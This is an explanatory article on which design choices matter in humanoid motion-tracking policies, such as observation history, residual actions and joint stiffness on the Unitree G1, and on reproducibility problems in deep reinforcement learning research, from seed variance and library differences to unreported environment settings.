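Park and colleagues measured how much performance drops when part of a benchmark's hand design is removed. Roboticists more often have to choose between two options that both work, such as having the policy remember ten past observations or twenty. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Fabio Amadio and Enrico Mingo Hoffman compared such options for the Unitree G1 humanoid. Their policy has to copy whatever human motion it receives, including walking, dancing and crouching.

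### One pipeline, changed one part at a time

The reference motions are recordings of people, converted to fit the G1's limbs. After filtering out unsuitable clips, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained on 11,151 motions and kept another 1,024 for testing. Every 20 milliseconds the policy receives 157 numbers:

- 93 about the robot: how fast its trunk is rotating, the direction of gravity, the angles and velocities of its 29 joints, and its previous action.
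- 64 about the reference at that moment: the angles and velocities of the same joints, and the trunk's horizontal velocity, turning rate, height and tilt.

The policy receives the current 157 numbers and 64 more, which a small convolutional network computes from the 157 numbers at each of the last ten steps (0.2 seconds). The policy outputs corrections to the reference joint angles, and a PD controller turns the corrected angles into torques. Training episodes start at random points in the clips, and clips that the robot tracks badly come up more often.

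Amadio and Mingo Hoffman changed one choice at a time and retrained from scratch. Each training run used 8,192 simulated robots and about 3.9 billion samples, and took 25 hours on one graphics card. They repeated the comparisons with one more random seed and found consistent trends. The table shows the change in average error on the test motions relative to the standard version. "Limbs" covers the torso, knees, ankles, elbows and wrists.

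| Change | Trunk position | Trunk orientation | Limb orientation | Joint angles | Joint velocities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | +38% | +50% | +11% | +10% | +17% |
| 20 past steps instead of 10 | −6% | −7% | +4% | +4% | +4% |
| No reference joint velocities | +7% | +14% | +9% | +8% | +15% |
| Corrections to a standing pose instead of the reference | +1% | −5% | +6% | +5% | 0% |
| Teacher-student training | −8% | +8% | −8% | −6% | −3% |

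Removing the history had the largest effect, mostly on the trunk. The average error in the trunk's position rose from 20 to 27 centimetres, and the error in its orientation rose from 7 to 10 degrees. The error in the limbs' positions rose by only about 4 millimetres. Doubling the history made the trunk slightly more accurate and the joints slightly less accurate, so Amadio and Mingo Hoffman kept the history at ten steps.

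### What a single snapshot hides

The policy has to match the reference's trunk velocity without observing the robot's own trunk velocity. If one foot is planted, the velocities of that leg's joints and the trunk's rotation determine how fast the trunk is moving, but a single snapshot doesn't show which foot is planted or whether it is slipping. This probably explains why removing the history worsened trunk tracking much more than joint tracking, since the robot measures joint angles and velocities directly. The policy also doesn't receive the robot's position or heading relative to the reference, so small errors can add up over a clip.

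A history also helps with noisy readings. During training, the simulator adds errors of up to 1.5 radians per second to each joint velocity but only 0.01 radians to each joint angle. Two angle readings taken 0.2 seconds apart therefore give the joint's average velocity to within 0.1 radians per second.

Contact is harder to detect from one observation. Pan and colleagues, whose humanoid climbs stairs without a camera, point out that a leg can have similar joint angles just before it meets flat ground, the edge of a stair or an irregular foothold, though each needs a different response. Low friction can go undetected even longer. A robot standing still gets the same sensor readings on a slippery floor as on one with good grip, until a foot slides and the leg's motion no longer matches the trunk's.

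Pan and colleagues also show that such evidence can arrive slowly. Their policy has a recurrent network, and during training a second network tries to reconstruct the shape of the ground from the recurrent network's memory. In one recorded climb up steps with a slope of about 0.3 radians, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians when a foot first hit a step. It overshot to more than 0.5 radians after 0.42 seconds, then moved towards the true value once the foot was supporting the robot on the first step, a second after the collision. This one-second delay is five times as long as the G1 policy's window, so a window that suits copying motions on flat ground may be too short for stairs.

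The policy could in principle work out the reference joint velocities from its history, which contains the last ten sets of noise-free reference angles. Errors still rose by 7% to 15% without the velocities, so the compressed history evidently doesn't preserve this information well enough. In the tests by Reda and colleagues, redundant inputs sometimes sped up learning but never improved the final result. Here the velocities, though redundant, still helped after 3.9 billion samples.

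### Information for the critic or a teacher

The simulator has exact values for everything missing from the snapshot. During training, designers often use these values, called privileged information, as long as the finished policy can work without them. For the G1, they include the trunk's linear velocity, its position relative to the reference, which feet are touching the ground, and the floor's friction.

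One common method gives privileged information only to the critic, whose estimates PPO uses to judge actions. Suppose a gait earns 100 on a floor with good grip and 60 on a slippery one, and the two floors are equally common. A critic that can't observe friction estimates 80 for both, so PPO rates every action 20 too high on the good floor and 20 too low on the slippery one. A critic that observes friction avoids this error. The real robot never runs the critic, so it doesn't need to measure friction.

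Teacher-student training gives the information to a policy instead. A teacher policy learns with all of it, and then a student, which receives only what the real robot can measure, learns to act like the teacher. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman train the student with PPO and an extra penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

The second term measures how much the student's action probabilities differ from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ falls from 0.1 to 0.07 during training. Imitation works less well when the teacher relies on something the student can't detect. If the teacher takes short steps on ice and long ones on concrete, a student that can't distinguish the two surfaces may learn medium steps, which suit neither. Pan and colleagues add that the student can also end up in situations the teacher's experience didn't cover.

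On the G1, teacher-student training lowered most errors by 3% to 8% but raised the trunk's orientation error by 8%, and it required a second full training run. The standard policy's critic already had the privileged information, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding a teacher. The experiments did not test removing that information from the critic as well.

Other designs encourage the policy to infer the hidden quantities from its history. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a 68-kilogram four-legged robot to keep walking when a motor loses power. The critic compresses the privileged information, including which motor has failed, into 32 numbers, and the policy learns to reproduce those numbers from its recent observations. Removing this objective lowered the average reward over five training runs.

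Pan and colleagues' reconstruction of the ground serves a similar purpose, but the policy never receives its output, and it only influences what the recurrent network keeps in memory. In training on terrain that got harder as the robots improved, their policy reached an average level of 5.5, compared with 4.2 for a plain network with no memory and 5.9 for a recurrent policy that received a map of the ground. When they removed the reconstruction but kept the memory, the robots made less progress, so the gain doesn't come from memory alone.

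### How long the history should be

Gravina and colleagues compared histories of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 observations, where 1 means only the current one, and trained five policies for each length. Most of the improvement came from going from 1 to 2, and they chose 3. Their policy receives joint angles but no joint velocities, which can be estimated from two successive sets of angles. That probably explains much of the improvement. The G1 policy already receives joint velocities, so its history must help in some other way.

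A similar experiment on the same robot gave a very different result. *Teleopit* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for controlling the G1 through a virtual-reality headset. It used the same simulator as Amadio and Mingo Hoffman and also passed ten past observations through a convolutional network. Removing the history lowered the success rate only from 74.0% to 73.5%, a difference of one clip out of 181. The error in the trunk's position didn't change, and the orientation error rose by 5%.

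Several differences might explain the disagreement:

- Wu and colleagues added a third as much noise to the joint velocities, so there was less for a history to correct.
- Their policy receives the reference trunk's full orientation, while the other receives only its tilt and turning rate.
- They averaged tracking errors only over attempts that lasted the full ten seconds, which leaves out the worst failures.

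No experiment separates these causes. The value of a history evidently depends on details that a comparison within one pipeline keeps fixed.

More history can also make a policy worse. In *MuGen*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher and a student on about 200 seconds of recorded walking to control a G1 humanoid. They tested the student on that recording and on about 90 seconds of new walking, using 1,024 simulated copies of the robot with varied physics. The table gives the share of copies that didn't fall.

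| Past steps for the teacher | Past steps for the student | Training motions | New motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81% | 73% |
| 0 | 5 | 88% | 95% |
| 2 | 5 | 87% | 68% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 26% |
| 2 | 10 | 69% | 48% |

The student did much better on new motions when it observed five past steps. Giving the teacher past steps only hurt, perhaps because the teacher already receives privileged information and the extra inputs make it easier to overfit such a small set of motions. Feng and colleagues attribute the harm to added noise and the networks' limited capacity. The fall to 20% looks more like a failed training run than the effect of three more teacher steps, and the table has only one result per setting. It also has no row with ten student steps and no teacher history, so the only evidence against a longer student window is the drop from 68% to 48% when the teacher had two past steps.

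*PRIOR* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) shortened the window from ten steps to six for a simulated humanoid with a depth camera. The average reward fell from 26.3 to 19.3, but the robot still crossed every type of terrain every time. Such a large drop is a little surprising, because the policy also has a recurrent network that can carry information for longer than the window. *RoboDreamer* (2026) compared windows of 20 to 45 steps and chose 35 as the best compromise between tracking and computation. Its policy can plan several actions at once, which may be why it benefits from a longer window.

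A policy that copies motion can also receive upcoming frames of the reference motion. *MoViC* (2026) always gave the policy ten past observations and varied how much of the upcoming motion it received. With only the next frame, the policy succeeded 90% of the time. Giving it a longer preview improved tracking, and a compressed summary of ten future frames worked at least as well as the frames themselves.

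### Which sensors a walking robot needs

A history partly substitutes for missing sensors. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) estimated how strongly each input influenced the actions of policies trained on a simulated four-legged robot for skills such as trotting, galloping and recovering its balance. Four inputs accounted for about 80% of the total influence: the joint angles, the direction of gravity, and the trunk's linear and angular velocities.

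This kind of analysis measures which inputs one policy relies on, but another policy might manage with different ones. Yu and colleagues therefore trained new policies on only the important inputs. These reached 94% to 99% of the performance of policies with all the inputs, while policies trained on only the unimportant inputs failed badly. Current readings also mattered more than past ones.

That last finding seems to conflict with the G1 results, but Yu and colleagues' list includes the trunk's linear velocity, which the G1 policy lacks. A real robot has to estimate this velocity or let the policy infer it from a history. If the current observation already contains the velocity, a history adds less.

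### Residual actions and stiffer joints

A residual action adds the policy's output to the reference angles instead of to a fixed standing pose. Reda and colleagues suggested that target angles work well for imitation because the reference already supplies good targets. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's comparison suggests that residual actions matter only a little. Without them, errors in the limbs and joint angles were about 5% larger, and the effect on the trunk was mixed. The policy still received the reference angles as inputs, so it could learn to add them itself.

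They also compared two ways of setting the joints' stiffness and damping. The standard version calculates both from the inertia $I$ of each motor, as felt at the joint:

$$k_p = I\omega^2, \qquad k_d = 2\zeta I\omega,$$

with $\omega = 2\pi \times 10$ radians per second and $\zeta = 2$. An unloaded joint then behaves like a heavily damped spring with a natural frequency of 10 hertz. The alternative follows several recent systems, which use higher hand-picked stiffnesses and multiply every output by 0.5.

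The difference is large at the waist. For bending forwards, the stiffness is 28.5 in the standard settings and 150 in the alternative. When the joint is at rest in its reference pose, an output of 1 commands a torque of 12.5 newton-metres with the standard settings and 75 with the alternative, which exceeds the joint's limit of 50.

Tracking was about equally good with both settings, so comparing tracking errors alone would have missed the differences in torque and oscillation. In simulation, the stiffer joints raised the average torque by only 2%, but they raised the peak torque by 13% over the whole body and by 41% in the upper body. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also compared the two policies on the real G1, using the same crouching motion. The average torque was 4.5 newton-metres for both, but with the stiffer joints the peak rose from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-metres and the ankles oscillated visibly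 more. This test covered only one motion, but its results agree with the simulation.

### Why every version finished every motion

All the versions, including the one without a history, completed all 1,024 test motions. The test was lenient, since nothing pushed the robot and a motion counted as complete unless the robot's torso touched the ground. A policy can be 27 centimetres out of place and still pass. Wu and colleagues used a stricter rule that ends an attempt when, for example, the trunk's height is wrong by more than 25 centimetres or its orientation by more than 1 radian. Their policy passed 74% of clips after a shortened training run and 91.7% after a full one.

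The options tested were also unlikely to fail. Most came from systems that other teams had already made to work, and none removed the shaped reward, the varied starting points or the early endings. Removing any one of these reduced the score of Park and colleagues' robot hand to zero. Long training also gives policies that learn more slowly time to catch up. Most single changes to a working setup changed the errors by less than 15%, and removing the history was the exception.

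Changes of a few percent may be due to chance. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman report how much the errors vary between motions but not between training runs, and two seeds are too few to estimate the variation between runs. They found larger differences when they retrained TWIST2, a complete system from another team, on the same motions. It placed the limbs 10% more accurately, but its other errors were 32% to 81% higher. None of the single changes in the table raised joint-velocity errors by more than 17%, so the gap must come from several choices together or from something they didn't vary. They changed one choice at a time because testing every combination would take far more training runs.

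An easy test can also hide a benefit. One version trained with random forces of up to 20 newtons on the hands, each lasting between half a second and two seconds. In simulation, where nothing pulled on the hands during the test, its tracking errors hardly changed. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman then hung weights from the real robot's right hand while the arm held a fixed pose, and measured how far the elbow moved:

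| Weight on the hand | Trained without hand forces | Trained with hand forces |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 13.3° | 3.0° |
| 4 kg | 15.5° | 6.6° |
| 6 kg | (not held) | 9.4° |

Each policy had only one trial, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is wide. Part of the reason is the soft elbow, with a stiffness of 14.25 newton-metres per radian. Holding a 4-kilogram weight 25 centimetres from the elbow takes about 10 newton-metres, so the policy has to command an angle about 40 degrees beyond the one it wants. Training without loads does little to teach a policy this correction. The other policy was trained with forces equal to the weight of 2 kilograms and handled three times as much.

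## What papers leave out, and why choices are seldom compared

Comparisons like the one on the G1 are rare. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman point out in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* that ablations in this field usually test the parts of one team's method, while comparisons between teams cover whole systems. A designer learns little from either about which single choice to copy. Many papers also leave out choices that affect their results. Researchers first documented this for learning algorithms, where several teams publish code for the same method.

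### Random seeds and versions of the code

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), PPO's predecessor, ten times on HalfCheetah and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random draws. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. By a t-test the groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although only chance separated them. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will differ more than others, so the result shows that five seeds can mislead but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own.

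They also ran three teams' implementations of TRPO with the same settings. The average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, and 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828 on Hopper. The implementation that did worst on HalfCheetah did best on Hopper. A researcher could therefore choose an implementation that makes the baseline look weak without readers noticing.

The policy network also mattered. When Henderson and colleagues replaced PPO's two 64-unit layers with layers of 400 and 300 units, the return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. Each update moved the policy about 34 times as far with the larger network, so the other settings probably no longer suited that network.

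### What gave PPO its lead

Researchers generally credited PPO's lead over TRPO to its clipping rule, which removes the incentive to change the policy further once an update has moved it a set distance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that the standard PPO code also contains nine details that the PPO paper barely describes or omits. Four of these change the rewards or observations before the algorithm receives them. The code divides each reward by the running standard deviation of the discounted reward sum, clips the result, rescales observations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and clips those too. The other five include the network's starting weights and a learning rate that decreases during training.

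Engstrom and colleagues then added such details to TRPO and removed them from PPO. Each score averages at least 80 runs.

| Algorithm | Extra details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The implementation details raised PPO's score on Hopper by 17% and TRPO's by 21%. Standard PPO beat plain TRPO there by 470 points, but by only 47 once TRPO had the details too. With the details, TRPO closed about half of PPO's lead on Walker2d and overtook PPO on Humanoid. Tuning may partly explain the Humanoid result, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but used the standard combination for PPO. They also found that PPO without its clipping rule but with a tuned set of details beat PPO with clipping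 and no details on all three robots.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained over 250,000 agents to compare more than 50 choices on five simulated robots. Agents learned almost nothing when every setting was drawn at random, so the researchers varied one group of related settings at a time and kept the rest at values known to work. Within each group they sampled combinations at random, because changing one setting while holding the others fixed can give misleading results.

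Their most surprising result was that the policy's starting weights, which papers rarely mention, mattered so much. Making the last layer's weights much smaller raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. An untrained policy with such weights outputs nearly the same gentle action whatever it observes, much as a robot's policy might start with small offsets around a standing pose. Rescaling the values the network has to predict, as PopArt does, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but hurt performance on Walker2d.

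Reda and colleagues found that treating time-outs correctly improved TD3 significantly in their walking experiments, but Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it made no difference to PPO-style training. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute this to the long limit of 1,000 steps, but Reda and colleagues had the same limit, so the algorithm probably matters too.

### How often papers leave out the environment

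These three studies mostly examined algorithms. The best count for the environment comes from computer security. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to problems such as intrusion detection and malware. Two reviewers rated each paper separately and then settled their disagreements, choosing the milder rating when the evidence was ambiguous.

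Only 27 papers (40.9%) specified the decision problem completely. Another 35 did so in part, and four didn't specify it at all. The reviewers also recorded which parts were unclear:

| Part of the decision problem | Papers in which it was unclear |
|---|---|
| State space | 22 (33.3%) |
| Transitions | 18 (27.3%) |
| Action space | 14 (21.2%) |
| Reward | 10 (15.2%) |

So papers described the reward best and the state worst. Yet in Park and colleagues' Humanoid task, the observations mattered far more than the reward. If that pattern holds elsewhere, readers often lack the details they need most, those about the state.

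Even a description that names every part of a reward can leave the problem underspecified if it omits their sizes. McFadden and colleagues give the example of rewarding the detection of attacks and penalising false alarms, which can produce very different behaviour depending on the sizes of the reward and penalties. "Forward speed plus a survival bonus" is just as vague, since the size of the bonus can determine whether a robot walks or stands still.

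The figures cover only security research, where researchers usually have to build a new environment for each task. Robotics researchers share more simulators and benchmark tasks, so their papers may do better, but there seems to be no comparable count. *Lowering reinforcement learning barriers for quadruped locomotion in the task space* (2024) attributes newcomers' difficulty in training four-legged robots partly to papers that lack full implementation details, but its abstract gives no figure. A broader survey of 400 papers from two general AI conferences found that none documented everything needed to reproduce its results (cited in Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026, *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*).

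### Five versions of PPO

Many researchers take their algorithm from a software library. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found 23 papers that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as equivalent, some of which switched between them from one experiment to the next.

"On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations" tested whether different implementations of PPO perform alike. It gave five popular versions the same hyperparameter values and trained each on 56 Atari games, with five runs per game, for 1,400 runs in all. OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. Tianshou's developers later traced its low scores to a misleading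 code example, so the comparison partly measured the libraries' documentation.

The three better versions still differed significantly in nine games. Chance alone would produce about three such differences in 56 tests at the usual 5% level, but some of the gaps were far too large for that:

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with a 108,000-frame limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
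| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |

Episode length caused the gap in the first three games. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL used a game interface that stops an episode after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play. Baselines used an older interface that let episodes run longer, which in Atlantis gives the agent more time to collect points. With the same limit, the versions no longer differed significantly in these games. The limit is part of the environment, but anyone comparing the libraries would have attributed the gap to their versions of PPO.

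Results still differed in six games, including Chopper Command, after this correction. When Hundal and colleagues reported the problem, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more possible causes, one of which was the handling of time-outs.

Hundal and colleagues also used a different library's DDPG to repeat part of a 2017 paper by Islam and others, which recommended settings for that algorithm on HalfCheetah. The 2017 paper found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 units beat two alternatives, and that unscaled rewards beat two ways of rescaling them. In the repeat, the large network only tied with a network of two 100-unit layers, and no reward scale was better than another. Batches of 128 worked best in both studies.

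Hundal and colleagues describe two of the three outcomes as flipped, which is a little strong. With five runs per setting on one robot, the repeat found no clear difference, not the opposite ranking. But a reader who followed the original advice with the other library could easily have seen no benefit.

### Defects that raise no error

A program with a broken environment often runs to the end and prints plausible numbers. Moumni and colleagues audited their own simulation of electric cars choosing charging stations and found five such defects:

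- The charging stations' random breakdowns and the agents' random choices drew on the same stream of random numbers. Agents draw different amounts, so two agents with the same seed faced different breakdowns.
- One experiment was meant to compare the reward with and without a correction. Part of the correction, a limit on the reward's size, stayed on in both versions.
- The program scaled down the distance to a station for the network's input, then passed the scaled number to the reward function, which scaled it down again. The penalty for detours ended up at no more than a ten-thousandth of its intended size.
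- A car that couldn't get a place counted as a new rejection every second, with a new penalty each time. In one setting, the program recorded 9,402 rejections per episode on average for 75 cars.
- The documentation listed 17 inputs for the network, but the network received 13. The four missing inputs described the stations' power.

A published reward table can't show how much effect each term has. The detour penalty, for example, had a weight of 1.0, which looks substantial, but it had almost no effect. The missing inputs did change behaviour. When Moumni and colleagues trained networks with 13 and with 17 inputs and compared them on the same 499 situations, the two networks preferred different actions about 16% of the time.

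They found no significant effect of the missing inputs on waiting times, completed charges, energy delivered or cars served. They also re-examined the earlier experiment on the reward correction, where three measures had seemed to get worse in one scenario. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the 24 comparisons remained significant.

These null results are weaker evidence than they look, because no effect, however large, could have been significant. The test compares seven pairs of runs, so even if all seven differ in the same direction, the smallest possible p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. With 24 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.05/24, or 0.002, for any result to be significant. That would have required at least ten pairs.

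### Why so few researchers compare environment choices

Several explanations are plausible, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The documented reason is that researchers inherit settings. Castro traces several Atari conventions to DQN's designers. The Atari platform's creators had used a frame skip of 5, but DQN changed it to 4, which became the standard. DQN also began each game with up to 30 idle actions to vary the start, and most software still does. Libraries have different defaults for some settings, such as whether losing a life ends the episode, so a researcher can make a choice without knowing it. It is plausible that people leave out settings because they never consciously chose them, but this is an inference.

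Researchers who work on algorithms also treat the benchmark as fixed. Castro sees this in their papers, which define an algorithm for an abstract decision process, test it on a benchmark, and seldom spell out how the decision process corresponds to the benchmark.

The third explanation is that comparing design choices earns researchers little credit. Castro argues that the success of agents that beat people at games has encouraged researchers to demonstrate performance at the expense of understanding why agents learn, which makes work without a better score seem less valuable. This is an informed argument rather than a measurement, but one recent paper's compute budget is consistent with it. *MINT* (2026), which proposes a change to algorithms that reuse stored experience, lists about 2,160 GPU-hours of experiments. The main comparison with other methods took 1,500 of these hours, one group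 of ablations on three of the method's own details took about 80, and larger ablations and sweeps took some of the rest.

Papers also leave out failed attempts. Henderson and colleagues found that papers often don't report the range of settings tried, and that some average only the best few of several runs. If scores follow a bell curve, averaging the best five of ten runs raises the result by about 0.74 standard deviations with no change to the method. The evidence for environments is indirect. Most designers in Booth and colleagues' survey had found their reward by trial and error, so each published reward probably followed a series of unpublished ones.

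Limited computing power is another reason choices are seldom compared, and some researchers cite it. Engstrom and colleagues tested every combination of only four of their nine details because they lacked the computing power to do more. Four on-off details give 16 combinations, while nine would have given 512.

### What a full comparison would cost

In the G1 study, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman considered two options each for the reference inputs, action type, joint stiffness, hand forces and training method, and three for the history length. Testing every combination once would take 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 96 runs of about 25 hours each.

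| Design of the experiment | Policies | GPU-hours per seed | Days on one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version and one change at a time | 8 | 200 | 8 |
| The same, plus every pair of changes | 28 | 700 | 29 |
| Every combination | 96 | 2,400 | 100 |

These are lower bounds, because half of the 96 combinations use teacher-student training, which needs a second run for the teacher. If every such combination needed its own teacher, the total would reach 3,600 hours, or 150 days. Running five seeds per combination would multiply these totals by five.

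Changing one choice at a time can miss good combinations, as Park and colleagues found. Testing all pairs (the middle row) would catch many of them with a bit over a quarter of the compute needed for the full set. Sampling combinations at random, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did, can also reveal interactions without testing every combination.

Cost is a weaker reason to skip comparisons on simpler tasks. Rudin and colleagues needed under 20 minutes to train a four-legged robot to climb stairs, and at that speed, training 96 combinations of design choices would take under 32 hours. Such comparisons are still uncommon for walking robots, so cost can't be the whole explanation.

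### What released code, checklists and fixed benchmarks can do

Released code, such as Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's, settles many questions that a paper leaves open, including how many inputs the network really has. But it doesn't record which designs failed, and it depends on other software whose defaults can change, as the Atari episode limit did between two interfaces. Moumni and colleagues didn't record the versions of several packages behind their older results and can no longer recover them. All five versions of PPO that Hundal and colleagues compared were also public.

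Moumni and colleagues turned the defects in their own code into eight checks that can be run without a new round of training. For example, two agents with the same seed must face the same random events, each reward term must fall in its declared range for a known input, one event must count once, and the documented number of inputs must match what the network receives. In later work on the same program, three of the checks exposed two new defects, but the checks didn't cover three others, including one in which a run set up for one period of the day simulated all three without warning. The checks come from a single project, and nobody has yet shown how well they work on another team's code.

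Another defence is that unreported environment choices don't matter if everyone uses the same benchmark, because they affect all methods alike. This is the best argument for leaving environments alone, and Castro, who wants more precise descriptions, also defends familiar benchmarks. Reviewers understand them, and professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy, so no researcher shaped the games to suit an algorithm. But researchers added the frame skip, clipped rewards and episode endings, and may have chosen them to suit their algorithms.

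The defence also requires that "the same benchmark" really is the same, and the Atlantis scores show that this is not always true. Even an identical environment can favour one algorithm, as Isaac Lab's action ranges favoured PPO over SAC. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of the Atari games and found that which of them did better depended on the subset. A fixed benchmark is a fair control for a claim about algorithms under its settings, but it does not show which settings to use on a new robot.

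### What a sufficient report contains

McFadden and colleagues ask for a full account of the states, actions, transitions and reward, in an appendix if necessary. Castro adds the discount factors, the length of the experiment, the software versions, and separate tasks for tuning and testing. Henderson and colleagues want every setting, enough seeds for a significance test, and a look at the behaviour itself, because a simulated swimmer that curled up and flailed earned a respectable return of about 130. Applied to a walking robot, and with a few items that the cases in this field suggest, the list looks like this:

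| Part | What the paper should state | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Each quantity, its scaling and noise, the number of past steps, and the length of the network's input | The charging network that received 13 of its 17 inputs |
| Actions | The meaning, scale and limits of each output, the joint gains, and how long each action lasts | The Go2's hip, where the same output demands 5 or 25 newton-metres |
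| Reward | The formula and weight of every term, and its typical size in training | The detour penalty that shrank to almost nothing |
| Starts and endings | The range of starting states, the definition of a fall, the time limit, and whether the algorithm bootstraps there | Hopper, which learned to throw itself forward at the time limit |
| Physics | The simulator, its time step, and each randomised quantity with its range | The bicycle robot that fell at once without randomisation |
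| Discount | The value used in training and the one used for scoring | Atari scores that rose when the discount went from 0.99 to 0.995 |
| Network and algorithm | Layer sizes, starting weights, normalisation and all other settings | The 66% gain from smaller starting weights |
| Software | The version of each library, and any default that the authors left unchanged | Atlantis with and without an episode limit |
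| Runs | The number of seeds, the results of all of them, and the spread between them | Two groups of five identical TRPO runs |
| Search | The settings tried, including those that failed, and the computing time spent | The best five of ten runs |

Most of this would fit on two or three pages of an appendix, and a team that has trained a policy already has nearly all of it in its configuration files. The exception is the last row, which the team has to record during the work and which is the only one that would help another designer know what not to try.

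To check the description, Hundal and colleagues recommend a method from software testing, which is to give two versions of a program the same input and investigate any differences in the results. They apply it to algorithms, with enough runs to separate a real difference from chance, but it would work for environments too. A second team could rebuild the robot's environment from the paper alone, run the published policy in both versions, and compare the observations and rewards step by step. This requires no training, and a reward term at a ten-thousandth of its stated size would show up in the first second.
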